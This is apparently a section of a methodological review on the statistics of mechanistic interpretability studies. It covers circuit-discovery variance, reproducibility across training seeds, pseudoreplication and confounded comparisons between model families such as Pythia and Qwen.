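Very few retrained copies of models above 410M parameters are public. Sellam and colleagues' MultiBERTs are 25 copies of one small model of a different type. An earlier set of ten GPT-2 runs covers only the 124M and 355M sizes. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of Llama-2 7B but never released them, so other researchers cannot measure interpretability scores on them. The three Llama-2 models in the steering and explanation studies are 17 to 170 times the size of the largest PolyPythia, and nobody can look up τ for them.

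### Which parts of a mechanism survive retraining?

A copy of a model may contain the same mechanism in a different place. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers should therefore say which aspect of a mechanism they expect to find again. He proposes five:

- its function, or what it does;
- its development, or when it appears during training;
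- its position in the network;
- its relations to other components;
- its configuration, meaning the region or geometric structure it occupies among the model's weights or activations.

Two components must at least do the same thing to count as the same mechanism, but this isn't enough, because two models can do the same thing in different ways. Exact position is a poor criterion. Each layer of a language model contains several *attention heads*, components that pass information between *tokens*, the pieces a tokenizer cuts text into. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 1 in layer 3 to do the same job in two separately trained copies of a model. The heads that do a given job could still be at a similar depth in both copies.

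Trott expects a mechanism to recur if it operates directly on tokens and clearly helps predict the next one. His main example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token after it will come next. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes. The heads appear at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and they work with the same kind of partner head. There is less reason to expect a mechanism to recur if people define it by an abstract human concept.

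He tested the idea on an even simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M at 16 points in training. For each head, he measured the average share of its attention that went to the previous token in ten English stories, then tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every size. Training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the highest score across all models and checkpoints. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these correlations are less impressive than they look. There were also no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so differences of a few hundred steps could go unnoticed. The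 850-step gap between two 160M models in *Copying Before Suppression* is only a little larger than that.

Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. The peak rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters (if the logarithms are base 10, as elsewhere in the paper), with a standard error of 0.01. This is better evidence for a size trend than most, because the study repeats training 36 times. But the study covers only four sizes from one family, and the peak is a maximum over all heads. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 70M model has 48, so the larger model would tend to have a higher maximum even if its heads were no different on average.

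Position was much less consistent. In the 14M models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and the layer varied even more between model sizes. The positional results, unlike the developmental ones, also changed when Trott defined these heads differently. This weakens the evidence for trends in position across model sizes. For example, the trend Ali and colleagues saw in the best layers for steering rests on differences of one or two layers, and retraining alone moved Trott's heads by one layer.

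Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results do not show what the heads contribute to the models' predictions. He answers the objection that previous-token heads are too easy a case by calling them a lower bound, because if nothing about them carried over between seeds, there would be little hope for complex circuits. But success with these heads tells us less about complex circuits than failure would have.

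Another objection is that nobody will need to generalise, because automated tools will soon find the circuits in any new model. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of how those circuits resemble each other. The tools may also give a different circuit each time, which is a more practical problem.

### Circuit discovery as a statistical estimate

In *Greater-Than*, a standard task for finding circuits, the prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a number above 41. The usual automated procedure has four steps:

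1. Write many pairs of prompts. Each pair has a normal prompt and an altered one, here with the first year changed to 1701.
2. Run the model on the normal prompt, but replace the signal on one *edge* (a connection between two components) with the signal from the altered prompt. The change in the output is that edge's score for that pair. Repeat this for every edge and every pair.
3. Average each edge's scores over all pairs.
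4. Keep the edges with the largest averages. They form the circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that this procedure works like an opinion poll. The average in step 3 estimates the average over every possible prompt of that kind, and another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different result. Step 4 can then magnify small differences, because a slight change in an edge's average can move it across the cut-off and so into or out of the circuit.

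Step 2 is also slow. GPT-2 small, the usual test model, has 32,491 edges, and testing each one takes a separate run for every pair. Most researchers instead use *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which estimates all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each signal changes. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the altered and the normal prompt.

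To separate the sources of noise, Méloux and colleagues first computed exact scores in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was typically about half its average, and with EAP it was often larger than the average. Step 3 reduces this noise by averaging over many pairs. If the standard deviation equals the average, averaging over 100 independent pairs gives a standard error of only 10% of the average. Whether the remaining noise changes the result depends on how many edges have scores close to the cut-off.

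They then repeated the whole procedure with EAP-IG and compared the circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The reruns used newly generated prompts, paraphrased prompts, or a *bootstrap*, which draws a new dataset at random from the old one, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The average index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means that they share about 72% of their edges.

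These averages cover different sets of tasks. On the five model-task combinations that all three include, the overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The order is surprising because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts. The results for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, show where the gap comes from.

| Type of rerun on IOI | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
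|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| New prompts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

With the bootstrap, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts, so they explained little of the behaviour. With new prompts, this error was only 15% for the base model and 22% for the Instruct version. In a related test, the Instruct model's IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. If two seven-edge circuits differ in one edge, their overlap drops to 0.75.

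The table only weakly supports Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that circuits are less stable in larger models. Llama-3.2-1B has roughly ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but it also has a different developer, architecture and training data. The Instruct version is a fine-tuned copy of the base Llama, so it isn't an independent third model. On IOI, the difference in stability between GPT-2 small and the base Llama almost disappears with new or paraphrased prompts. The difference remains on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time and the Llama models' circuits had overlaps of 0.77 to 0.80 when the prompts were new.

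The method's settings can matter more than the data. On Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the Instruct model. The circuits shared three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. If two nearly separate circuits account for the behaviour equally well, even unlimited data may not be enough to tell which is right. The researchers call this non-identifiability and caution that unstable results are consistent with it but do not prove it.

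The results are partly consistent. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, only 464 appeared in any of the 330 circuits found when many settings were varied at once, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of those circuits.

### Noise that more data cannot remove

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. *Resampling variance* occurs when new prompts of the same kind give a different circuit, and *rephrasing variance* occurs when rewording the prompts gives a different circuit. *Sample-wise variance* occurs when one circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well on some prompts and badly on others.

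For resampling variance, they propose a better way of scoring edges. EAP-IG moves from the altered prompt to the normal one in *K* equal steps and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a signal. But a signal may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

score = Σ gradientₖ × (signalₖ₊₁ − signalₖ).

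They construct an example with two branches whose true effects are 2/3 and 1, in which the EAP-IG formula ranks the smaller effect higher. CEAP ranks such cases correctly whenever the branches' contributions are additive. To test it, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Circuits from different samples overlapped about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more. Part of the resampling variance therefore came from an avoidable flaw in the method.

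Variance from rephrasing prompts is harder to remove, because models use different circuits for different sentence patterns. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups barely overlapped. In 12 small models trained on code, circuits for different patterns shared some of their edges, but far from all. Their average overlap was 0.21 to 0.45, compared with about 0.03 for two random circuits of the same size, which was about 5% of all edges.

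In one case, the full model favoured plural verbs by 0.12 on a prompt about teachers and a parent. With the circuit taken from a prompt about senators who like television, the model favoured singular verbs by 0.22 on the same teacher prompt.

This may be compatible with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb task, where the split in GPT-2 small is so sharp, and they derived each circuit from an average over a whole dataset. An average can be stable because the mix of patterns stays the same, even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. A few tasks in fairly small models are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but the results do mean that a circuit's stability holds only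 for the wordings tested.

Sample-wise variance turned out to be mostly harmless. The usual score, unfaithfulness, is

|1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|,

where the effect is the change in output between the altered and the normal prompt. It reached about 20 for one prompt in GPT-2 small, while most prompts of the same pattern had low scores. The cause is the division. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20. If they are 0.50 and 0.70, the gap is the same but unfaithfulness is only 0.4. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, so that a few prompts with tiny effects do not dominate the result.

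### A stable answer about one model

Researchers can also reduce method noise by running an existing method many times and keeping what recurs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deletes a random part of the dataset, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if a large enough share of the runs, usually 95%, include it. If the runs don't consistently include or exclude it, the procedure abstains and leaves it out.

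This comes with a mathematical guarantee. If each example has a probability *p* of deletion and the threshold is *q*, then with 99.9% confidence no decision to include or exclude a component would change after up to

*r* = log(1.5 − *q*) / log *p*, rounded down,

additions, removals or replacements in the dataset. With the default image settings (*p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.95), *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50. For GPT-2 small, *r* reaches 59 with *p* = 0.99, but each run then sees on average only one of the 100 prompts.

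The certified circuits were also smaller. On Greater-Than, they needed 75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits for the same accuracy. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they retained 34% of the components and classified 95% of images correctly, while the ordinary circuits retained 70% and classified 83% correctly. These image accuracies need some caution because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. The evidence for stability does not have this problem, and Anani and colleagues report that the certified circuits also converge when they repeat the procedure with different random seeds.

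Those seeds decide which examples the procedure deletes. The pretrained network stays the same, so the agreement shows that ω is small but doesn't measure τ. Two separately pretrained copies of GPT-2 small could have different circuits even if the method found the same circuit on every run within each copy. Similarly, repeating circuit extraction many times in each of five Pythia models still gives researchers only five subjects for a question about size. Retraining model organisms takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but if the copies all start from one pretrained model, they show only the variation that fine-tuning adds. To measure τ for circuits, researchers would have to run a stabilised method on separately pretrained copies, such as the ten 410M PolyPythias.

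## How do differences between datasets hide or create a trend?

Most papers test each model on several datasets and report an average, but the effect of size can differ from one dataset to the next. Here is an invented example with three models and four datasets.

| Dataset | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Gain from small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | 72 | +12 |
| B | 70 | 64 | 61 | −9 |
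| C | 50 | 63 | 58 | +8 |
| D | 80 | 82 | 83 | +3 |
| Average | 65 | 68.75 | 68.5 | +3.5 |

The score rises steadily with model size on dataset A, falls steadily on B, and peaks at the medium model on C. Even so, a paper could truthfully report that the large model scores 3.5 points higher than the small one. A researcher who had tested only A or only B would have found a clean trend, upward on A and downward on B.

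The four gains have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so the standard error of their average is 9.1/√4, or 4.6. With only four gains, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average, from about −11 to +18 points. The average is therefore little evidence that size would help on a fifth dataset.

That interval treats the four datasets as a random sample of all the datasets the claim is about. This is rarely accurate, since researchers tend to pick datasets that are popular or easy to get. If the claim concerns only these four, the differences between the gains don't count as error, and only prompt noise makes the average uncertain.

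Either way, the interval leaves out the variation between models. Suppose an unlucky training seed made this large model 5 points worse on every dataset than a typical model of its size. A typical large model would have produced gains of +17, −4, +13 and +8, which average 8.5. These gains have the same spread, so the interval would have been just as wide. A reader can't detect the 5-point loss from the table, because it affects all four datasets equally.

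Averages can also create a trend when researchers don't test all the models on the same datasets. If the researcher had not run the small model on D, its average over the other three datasets would be 60. The large model's average over all four would still be 68.5, an apparent gain of 8.5 points. On the three datasets used for both models, the gain is only 3.7 points. The rest comes from including D, the dataset with the highest scores, in only the large model's average.

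### What goes into each score

Each score in a table like this one is a sum of several parts:

score = average + size effect + model effect + dataset effect + dataset-specific size effect + noise.

- The *size effect* is the change with the logarithm of model size that all datasets share. It is what a size trend is supposed to describe.
- The *model effect* is how much higher or lower one particular model scores, on every dataset, than its size would predict. Its standard deviation is the between-model variation τ.
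- The *dataset effect* is how high scores tend to be on that dataset.
- The *dataset-specific size effect* makes the slope steeper or shallower on one dataset than on average. Call the standard deviation of these slopes δ.
- The *noise* is everything else in one cell of the table, with standard deviation η.

If every model takes every dataset, the dataset effects cancel out when a researcher compares models. For *J* datasets, the standard error of the estimated slope is then

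√(τ²/*S* + δ²/*J* + η²/(*JS*)),

where *S* is the sum of squared distances between the logarithms of the model sizes and their average, as in the earlier formula for a slope. More datasets increase *J*, which shrinks the second and third terms. The first term doesn't contain *J*, so the model effect stays the same however many datasets the researcher adds.

If the models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and τ is 5 points, δ is 8 and η is 3, the standard error with four datasets is 8.2 points per tenfold increase in size. With forty datasets it is 7.0, and adding more can't bring it below 6.8. Training a second model at each size brings it to 6.4 with only four datasets, so three extra models would help more than any number of extra datasets. This depends on the values chosen. If τ were only 1 point, going from four datasets to forty would cut the standard error from 4.7 to 2.0.

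The noise term also includes any real tendency of a model to do unusually well or badly on one dataset. The medium model's 63 on dataset C might be an example, but with one score per cell, nobody can separate such a tendency from ordinary measurement error. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, has the same problem. It has one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so it leaves out a term for the three together, on the grounds that the term "would simply re-label noise". Testing the medium model on more prompts from C could show whether it really does well there. To find out whether medium-sized models in general do well on C, the researcher would have to test other medium-sized models.

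### Thirty scores from three models

Three models tested on ten datasets give 30 scores, but these are not 30 independent observations of the effect of model size, because each model contributes ten of them. Treating them as independent when calculating a p-value lowers the correlation needed for statistical significance from 0.997, the threshold for three observations, to 0.36.

This is pseudoreplication again, because each model contributes ten scores. If one model happens to be weak for its size, all ten of its scores will be low, and the calculation will count this one accident ten times.

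Suppose that size has no effect and that model effects vary as much as the noise within each cell (τ equals η). If a researcher subtracts each dataset's average, fits a line to the 30 scores and treats them as independent, they will find a statistically significant size trend roughly 55% of the time, when it should be 5%. Adding datasets raises the false positive rate further, because the analysis treats more scores as independent while the number of models stays at three.

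The simplest remedy is to average each model's scores over the datasets and then test the three averages. If every model has a score on every dataset, averaging loses almost no information about the effect of size. It also makes clear that the real sample size is three models.

A more flexible method is a *mixed model*, which distinguishes fixed from random effects. A *fixed effect* describes something of specific interest to the researcher, such as the difference between two named models. A *random effect* describes variation among items that represent a larger group, such as test questions that could have been replaced by others of the same kind. Treating an effect as fixed or random determines whether the results apply only to the items studied or also to the larger group.

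Studies that rank models usually treat the models as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does so because researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also treats models as fixed, and treats questions as random, in a comparison of six models. It finds that this analysis can change which claims about the ranking are supported if the random effects are set up correctly, and it gives its own first attempt as an example of an incorrect setup.

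This choice makes sense for ranking six named models. But a claim about size is meant to hold for models that nobody has tested, so the model effect has to be random, and the analysis has to estimate τ from the models in the sample.

Three models are too few for that. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that methods that allow for this kind of clustering become highly unreliable with fewer than about five independent models. It advises researchers to treat such results as essentially descriptive and not to generalise them beyond the models tested. One problem is that the estimate of τ can be zero by chance. The software then treats the 30 scores as independent, which is the mistake the mixed model was supposed to prevent. In the example with ten datasets, this would happen about one time in four.

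### Seventy-five circuits from five models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading pooled results can be. It examines whether models use different circuits for rare and common words, mainly through a copying task. The prompt is a string of unrelated words in which the same five-word sequence appears twice. A sixth word follows the first appearance, and the model should produce that word after the second.

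The prompts covered five conditions: four bands of word frequency, plus a control with words sampled according to their frequency in the training data. Each condition had three separately drawn sets of words, and a circuit was extracted for each set in Pythia models of 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B and 1.4B parameters, giving 75 circuits (5 conditions × 5 models × 3 sets). The extraction method starts with the whole network and tests edges one at a time, keeping only those whose removal would change the output by more than a set amount.

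Circuits for rare and common words contained somewhat different edges but performed much the same function. To test this, the researchers took the edges shared by all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose. *Transfer efficiency* is the rise in the other conditions as a percentage of the rise in the condition the added edges came from, so 100% means those edges are not specialised at all.

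| Pythia model | Share of the model's edges in a circuit | Share of circuit edges found in all conditions | Transfer efficiency, copying | Transfer efficiency, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 73.7% | 81.4% | 97.1% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 50.7% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 36.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 38.9% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 27.2% | 97.0% | 97.6% |

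When the researchers pooled copying-task circuits from all five models, circuits that kept more of their model's edges also had more edges in common across conditions, with a correlation of 0.96. But within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01.

The table shows that the 0.96 correlation comes from the five models falling in the same order on both measures. In a plot of all the circuits, each model's circuits would form a tight cluster, and the five clusters would line up. The correlation describes differences between models, so its sample size is five. A perfect match between two rankings of five models has a p-value of 1/60, which is reasonable evidence but much weaker than dozens of independent circuits would give.

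The correlation of 0.01 within models shows only that changing the words in the prompt did not move the two measures together. Over 99% of the variation in both measures lies between models, so neither varies much within a model, and a correlation there would be hard to detect. The two measures could still be related across models.

*Simpson's paradox* occurs when a pattern in pooled data reverses within the groups that make up the pool. (People also use the term more loosely when the pattern only disappears.) Two other correlations from the study are an example. Across all 75 circuits, a circuit's accuracy had a correlation of +0.59 with its number of edges, but −0.46 with its share of the model's edges. So larger circuits tended to be more accurate by the first measure of size and less accurate by the second.

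Within a single model, the share is the number of edges divided by a fixed total, so both measures have the same correlation with accuracy. The pooled correlations differ in sign, so at most one can match the sign within any given model. This difference comes entirely from the models' totals, which range from 1,324 edges in the 70M model to 80,581 in the 410M and 1.4B models.

The researchers checked many pairs of measures in this way and found Simpson's paradox in 47 of 80 pairs that compared a circuit's structure with its function, and in 66 of 80 that compared structure with the model's internal representations. These counts include correlations that shrank without clearly reversing, such as one that went from −0.96 in the pooled data to an average of −0.12 within models. Even true reversals would be common if two measures were unrelated within models, because the average within-model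 correlation would then have the opposite sign from the pooled correlation about half the time by chance. The counts are therefore better evidence that the pooled relationships are missing within models than that they reverse. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend that studies of several model sizes report both pooled and per-model statistics.

### Is it the size or just the model?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that "model scale" accounts for 92.3% of the variation in their functional measures, against 3.4% for word frequency. The calculation treats the five models as five categories, so the 92.3% covers any difference between them, whether or not it is related to size. For example, which model a circuit came from accounts for 93% of the variation in circuit accuracy, but the correlation between accuracy and size is only 0.29. Average accuracy rises from 42% in the 70M model to 96%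 at 410M, then falls to 88% at 1.4B.

The researchers say that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of network layout, task performance and the number of redundant pathways, which all vary with size. They think task performance is probably the main driver. They argue that the 160M and 1B models behave similarly despite their different parameter counts and have networks of about the same size (11,467 and 10,009 edges), whereas the 70M model differs mostly because it does the task poorly. This is plausible, but network layout could also explain the similarity between the 160M and 1B models, since they have similar edge counts and both do the task well.

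Testing a second task helps more than further analysis of the first. On copying, transfer efficiency rises from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest, with most of the rise between 70M and 160M. The 70M model gets only 30% to 67% of the copying prompts right, depending on word frequency, while the other models all get at least 92.9%. On subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency ranges from 95.7% to 97.9% across the five models, with no trend by size. The apparent size trend on copying may therefore mostly reflect the 70M model's low accuracy on that task.

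Another result held in all five models but depended on the task. On copying, circuits found with rarer words worked better on common words than the other way round, by between 4.7 and 20.4 percentage points. On subject-verb agreement, the direction reversed in four of the five models. The researchers suggest that the asymmetry on copying arose because circuits for rarer words were larger on that task, which was not the case on subject-verb agreement. A result that holds in five models is good evidence about those models on that task, but it still needs to be tested on a second dataset.

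### Letting the slope vary

An analysis can allow for such differences by giving each dataset its own slope. Estimating every slope separately would make each one noisy, so a common compromise is to use *random slopes*. This method treats the slopes as coming from one distribution and estimates its average and standard deviation. It pulls each dataset's slope towards the average, more strongly when that dataset has little data.

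In the invented table at the start, the average gain is 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 9.1. If gains on other datasets followed a normal distribution with those values, about 35% of datasets would show a decline with size, which is more useful to know than the average alone.

The same method works for properties other than size. *DEPART* uses random slopes to let each of its seven models respond differently to *fertility*, the number of pieces a tokenizer splits a typical word into. It avoids estimating hundreds of separate effects because the estimates would be unstable.

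*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied random slopes to a much larger sample, more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The leaderboard's six benchmarks measure capabilities such as mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, so the results are not direct evidence about interpretability scores. But they show how much the effect of model size can vary when there are enough models to measure it.

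Each score is a model's result on one benchmark, and the equation is an extended version of the one above:

score = average + β · log₁₀(size) + Σ(*u* + *v* · log₁₀(size)) + noise.

Here β is the average slope. Each *u* shifts one group's scores up or down, and each *v* makes that group's slope steeper or shallower. The groups are benchmarks, model architectures, contributors (the accounts that submitted the models), types of fine-tuning, and combinations of these.

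On average, larger models did better. The published variances imply a gain of about 11 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the slopes of this trend varied widely, with a standard deviation that was 94% of the average slope. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, larger models would do worse in about one in seven combinations of benchmark, architecture, contributor and fine-tuning. Hardy and colleagues conclude that an average scaling law would be misleading. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the variation in slopes, more than any other source, followed by contributors at 17% and architectures at 13%.

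Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of all variation in scores to model size, counting both the average slope and the differing slopes. The average slope alone accounts for 13.5% when they leave the differing slopes out of the total. Someone who read the 40% as the predictive power of size would greatly overestimate how well size alone predicts a score.

The 40% share also depends on the scale used for model size, which is the logarithm of the number of parameters in billions. A 1B model is at zero on this scale, and the reported figures imply that the average model has roughly 7 billion parameters. At that size, the differing slopes already produce a gap between the benchmarks. The calculation attributes this gap to size, even though it is the same for every 7B model. If the calculation counted only variation between models of different sizes, the share would be about 18%.

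A further analysis separated what the six benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each. The common part rose strongly with size, and its slope was very stable. Much less was left over for the individual benchmarks. The part specific to MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, also rose with size, but the part specific to instruction-following did not, and depended mostly on fine-tuning. A benchmark's score can therefore rise with size mainly because models get better in general, rather than because they improve at the particular skill it is meant to test.

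Many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so the 4,000 models are not independent observations. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and try to account for it with their groups. They also caution that the data are observational, so the slopes do not show the causal effect of model size.

The study has a sample of six benchmarks for estimating how much slopes differ between benchmarks. The between-benchmark standard deviation of the slopes was 5.7 points per tenfold increase in model size. Even if the study had measured each slope perfectly, a 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation would run from about 3.5 to 14 points. The researchers would need more benchmarks to narrow this interval, because adding models would only improve the slope estimates for the existing six.

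## Can the effect of size be separated from the effect of training?

Even with more than 4,000 models, Hardy and colleagues could not show what model size causes, because developers change many other things along with size. In a study of six models from two families, the problem can be impossible to fix by analysis. Suppose that every model with some property comes from one family and every model without it comes from the other. The score is then

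score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(size) + *c* · property + *d* · family + error,

where *property* is 1 for models that have it and 0 for the rest, and *family* is 1 for models from the first family and 0 for the rest. In this sample the two variables are equal for every model, so the data can only reveal the sum *c* + *d*. If the first family scores 10 points higher at a given size, the property may add all 10 points. It may also add nothing, or add 30 while something else in the training pipeline takes away 20. More prompts won't help, and neither will more models from the same two families. The researcher needs a model that has the property without the rest of the family's pipeline, or the pipeline without the property.

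The effect of size is easier to separate from the effect of family when each family comes in several sizes, because comparing models within a family holds most of the training pipeline fixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on models of several sizes in each of four families. It reports that probe scores rise with size and that differences between families are minor. But this design provides little evidence about why families differ, and some papers make claims about that from a comparison of two families.

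### Three Pythia models against three Qwen models

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how hard a model's circuits are to isolate depends more on the design of its attention heads than on its size. Many researchers expect circuits to become harder to isolate as models grow. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Matching queries with keys determines how much attention each earlier token gets, and the values carry the information the head passes on. In standard *multi-head attention*, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one set of keys and values (a key-value head), which saves memory.

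Pythia uses multi-head attention, and Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, uses grouped-query attention. Venkatesh tested three models from each family on three tasks: completing a sentence with the correct name (IOI), continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens (induction), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". The interpretability score is the number of heads he had to switch off, in order of importance, to destroy 80% of a model's performance. A low number means a concentrated circuit, which should be easier to study. He ran the factual task once on the facts each model completed correctly and once on the facts that all three models in a family completed correctly.

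| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models have lower counts in every column. On induction, the count is 6 ablations (heads switched off) for Qwen2.5-7B and 22 for Pythia-1.4B, which is a fifth of its size. Switching off the most important head on IOI reduced the Qwen models' preference for the right name by 90% to 175%, where a reduction over 100% means the model then preferred the wrong name. Switching off a random head in a middle layer did no damage. A plausible mechanism for the lower counts is that a key-value head serving several query heads is a natural bottleneck. A size trend would not easily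 explain why the largest Qwen model is more concentrated than the smallest Pythia model on all three tasks.

However, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate architecture from training. He considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation, but says that isolating its effect would require matched models trained with and without it. The prompts also differed, since the Pythia models completed plain sentences while the Qwen models answered questions. In the equation above, attention design is the property, and the other differences are part of *d*.

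There are also too few models for a significance test. A *permutation test* measures how often a result at least this extreme would occur if the family labels were random. There are 20 ways to pick three models out of six, and two of them separate the families completely (one in each direction), so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, the lowest that three models against three can produce. The comparison is weaker still on induction, because Pythia-160M cannot do the task, which leaves two models against three and a p-value of at least 0.20.

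Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they treat the six models as independent. A claim about attention design rests on comparing one family with one other. Testing three tasks shows that the difference between these families is broad, but it doesn't increase the number of families compared.

### What counts as one head?

The score itself is also a problem, because switching off a key-value head in a Qwen model silences every query head that shares it, which is six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. On IOI, the Qwen models lose 7, 6 and 7 query heads and the Pythia models lose 5, 2 and 3, so the Pythia circuits are smaller by that count. Some of the silenced Qwen heads may not matter, but the method cannot switch them off separately. In each Qwen model, the five highest-scoring IOI heads all share one key-value head.

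On factual recall, the gap is too large for this to explain when the test uses facts that every model in the family can recall. The Pythia models then need 135, 50 and 93 heads. When each model is tested on the facts that it can recall itself, Pythia-6.9B needs only four heads.

In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive group of heads is in the first layer and is the same for IOI and for facts. Because these tasks are very different, a simpler explanation is that losing this group damages the model's processing of any text. The controls don't test this explanation because they switched off heads in other layers. Measuring how much the same ablation harms prediction of ordinary text would test it.

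Venkatesh also argues that Qwen circuits are more stable, because the same heads dominate on both sets of facts. But the two sets overlap much more for Qwen. The facts that every model in the family recalls make up 70% to 86% of the facts that each Qwen model recalls. They make up only 32% for Pythia-1.4B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B, because the 160M model recalls so few. For the 160M model itself, they make up 92%, and the count is the same on both sets. The difference in stability may therefore come from including a very small Pythia model.

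The evidence against size as the explanation is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among the facts that each model knows, the count for Pythia falls from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grow. At about 7B, the difference between the families is only 4 versus 1.

### An abrupt change with one model on one side

The paper also claims that factual recall in Qwen2.5 undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, collapsing to a single bottleneck in the larger models. According to one passage, the 0.5B model needs eight ablations and the larger two need one each. But the results table lists one ablation for the 0.5B model on both sets of facts, and another sentence in the same section matches the table. If the table is right, the number of heads does not change.

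The most important head does change location, from layer 4 in the 0.5B model to layer 0 in the other two. Switching off all the heads in layer 0 reduces accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, compared with 97% and 93% in the larger ones. The 0.5B model also differs on IOI, where its top head is in the last layer and the other two models' top heads are in the first.

These differences are large, but only one model is below the supposed threshold. It may be unusual because of its size, its training run, or its 24 layers (the others have 28). If one of three models is unusual for reasons unrelated to size, there is a two-in-three chance that it is the smallest or the largest, and either would look like a threshold. The IOI result comes from the same 0.5B model, so it does not add a second model below the threshold.

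### What matched training runs would settle

Researchers could test the effect of attention design directly by training pairs of models that differ only in that design, with the same data, tokenizer, recipe and size. Two training seeds at each of three sizes would take twelve training runs and give six pairs. If the model with grouped-query attention had the more concentrated circuit in all six, the p-value would be 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. The same runs would also show whether the effect of attention design changes with size. Researchers would need to switch off each query head's output separately to make ablations comparable between the two designs.

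If the difference disappeared in matched pairs, something else in the pipelines, such as the data or tokenizer, would have to be causing it. If it remained, grouped-query attention would be a cause, at least under that recipe. Small models would be enough for a first answer, since Venkatesh reports the difference at every size.
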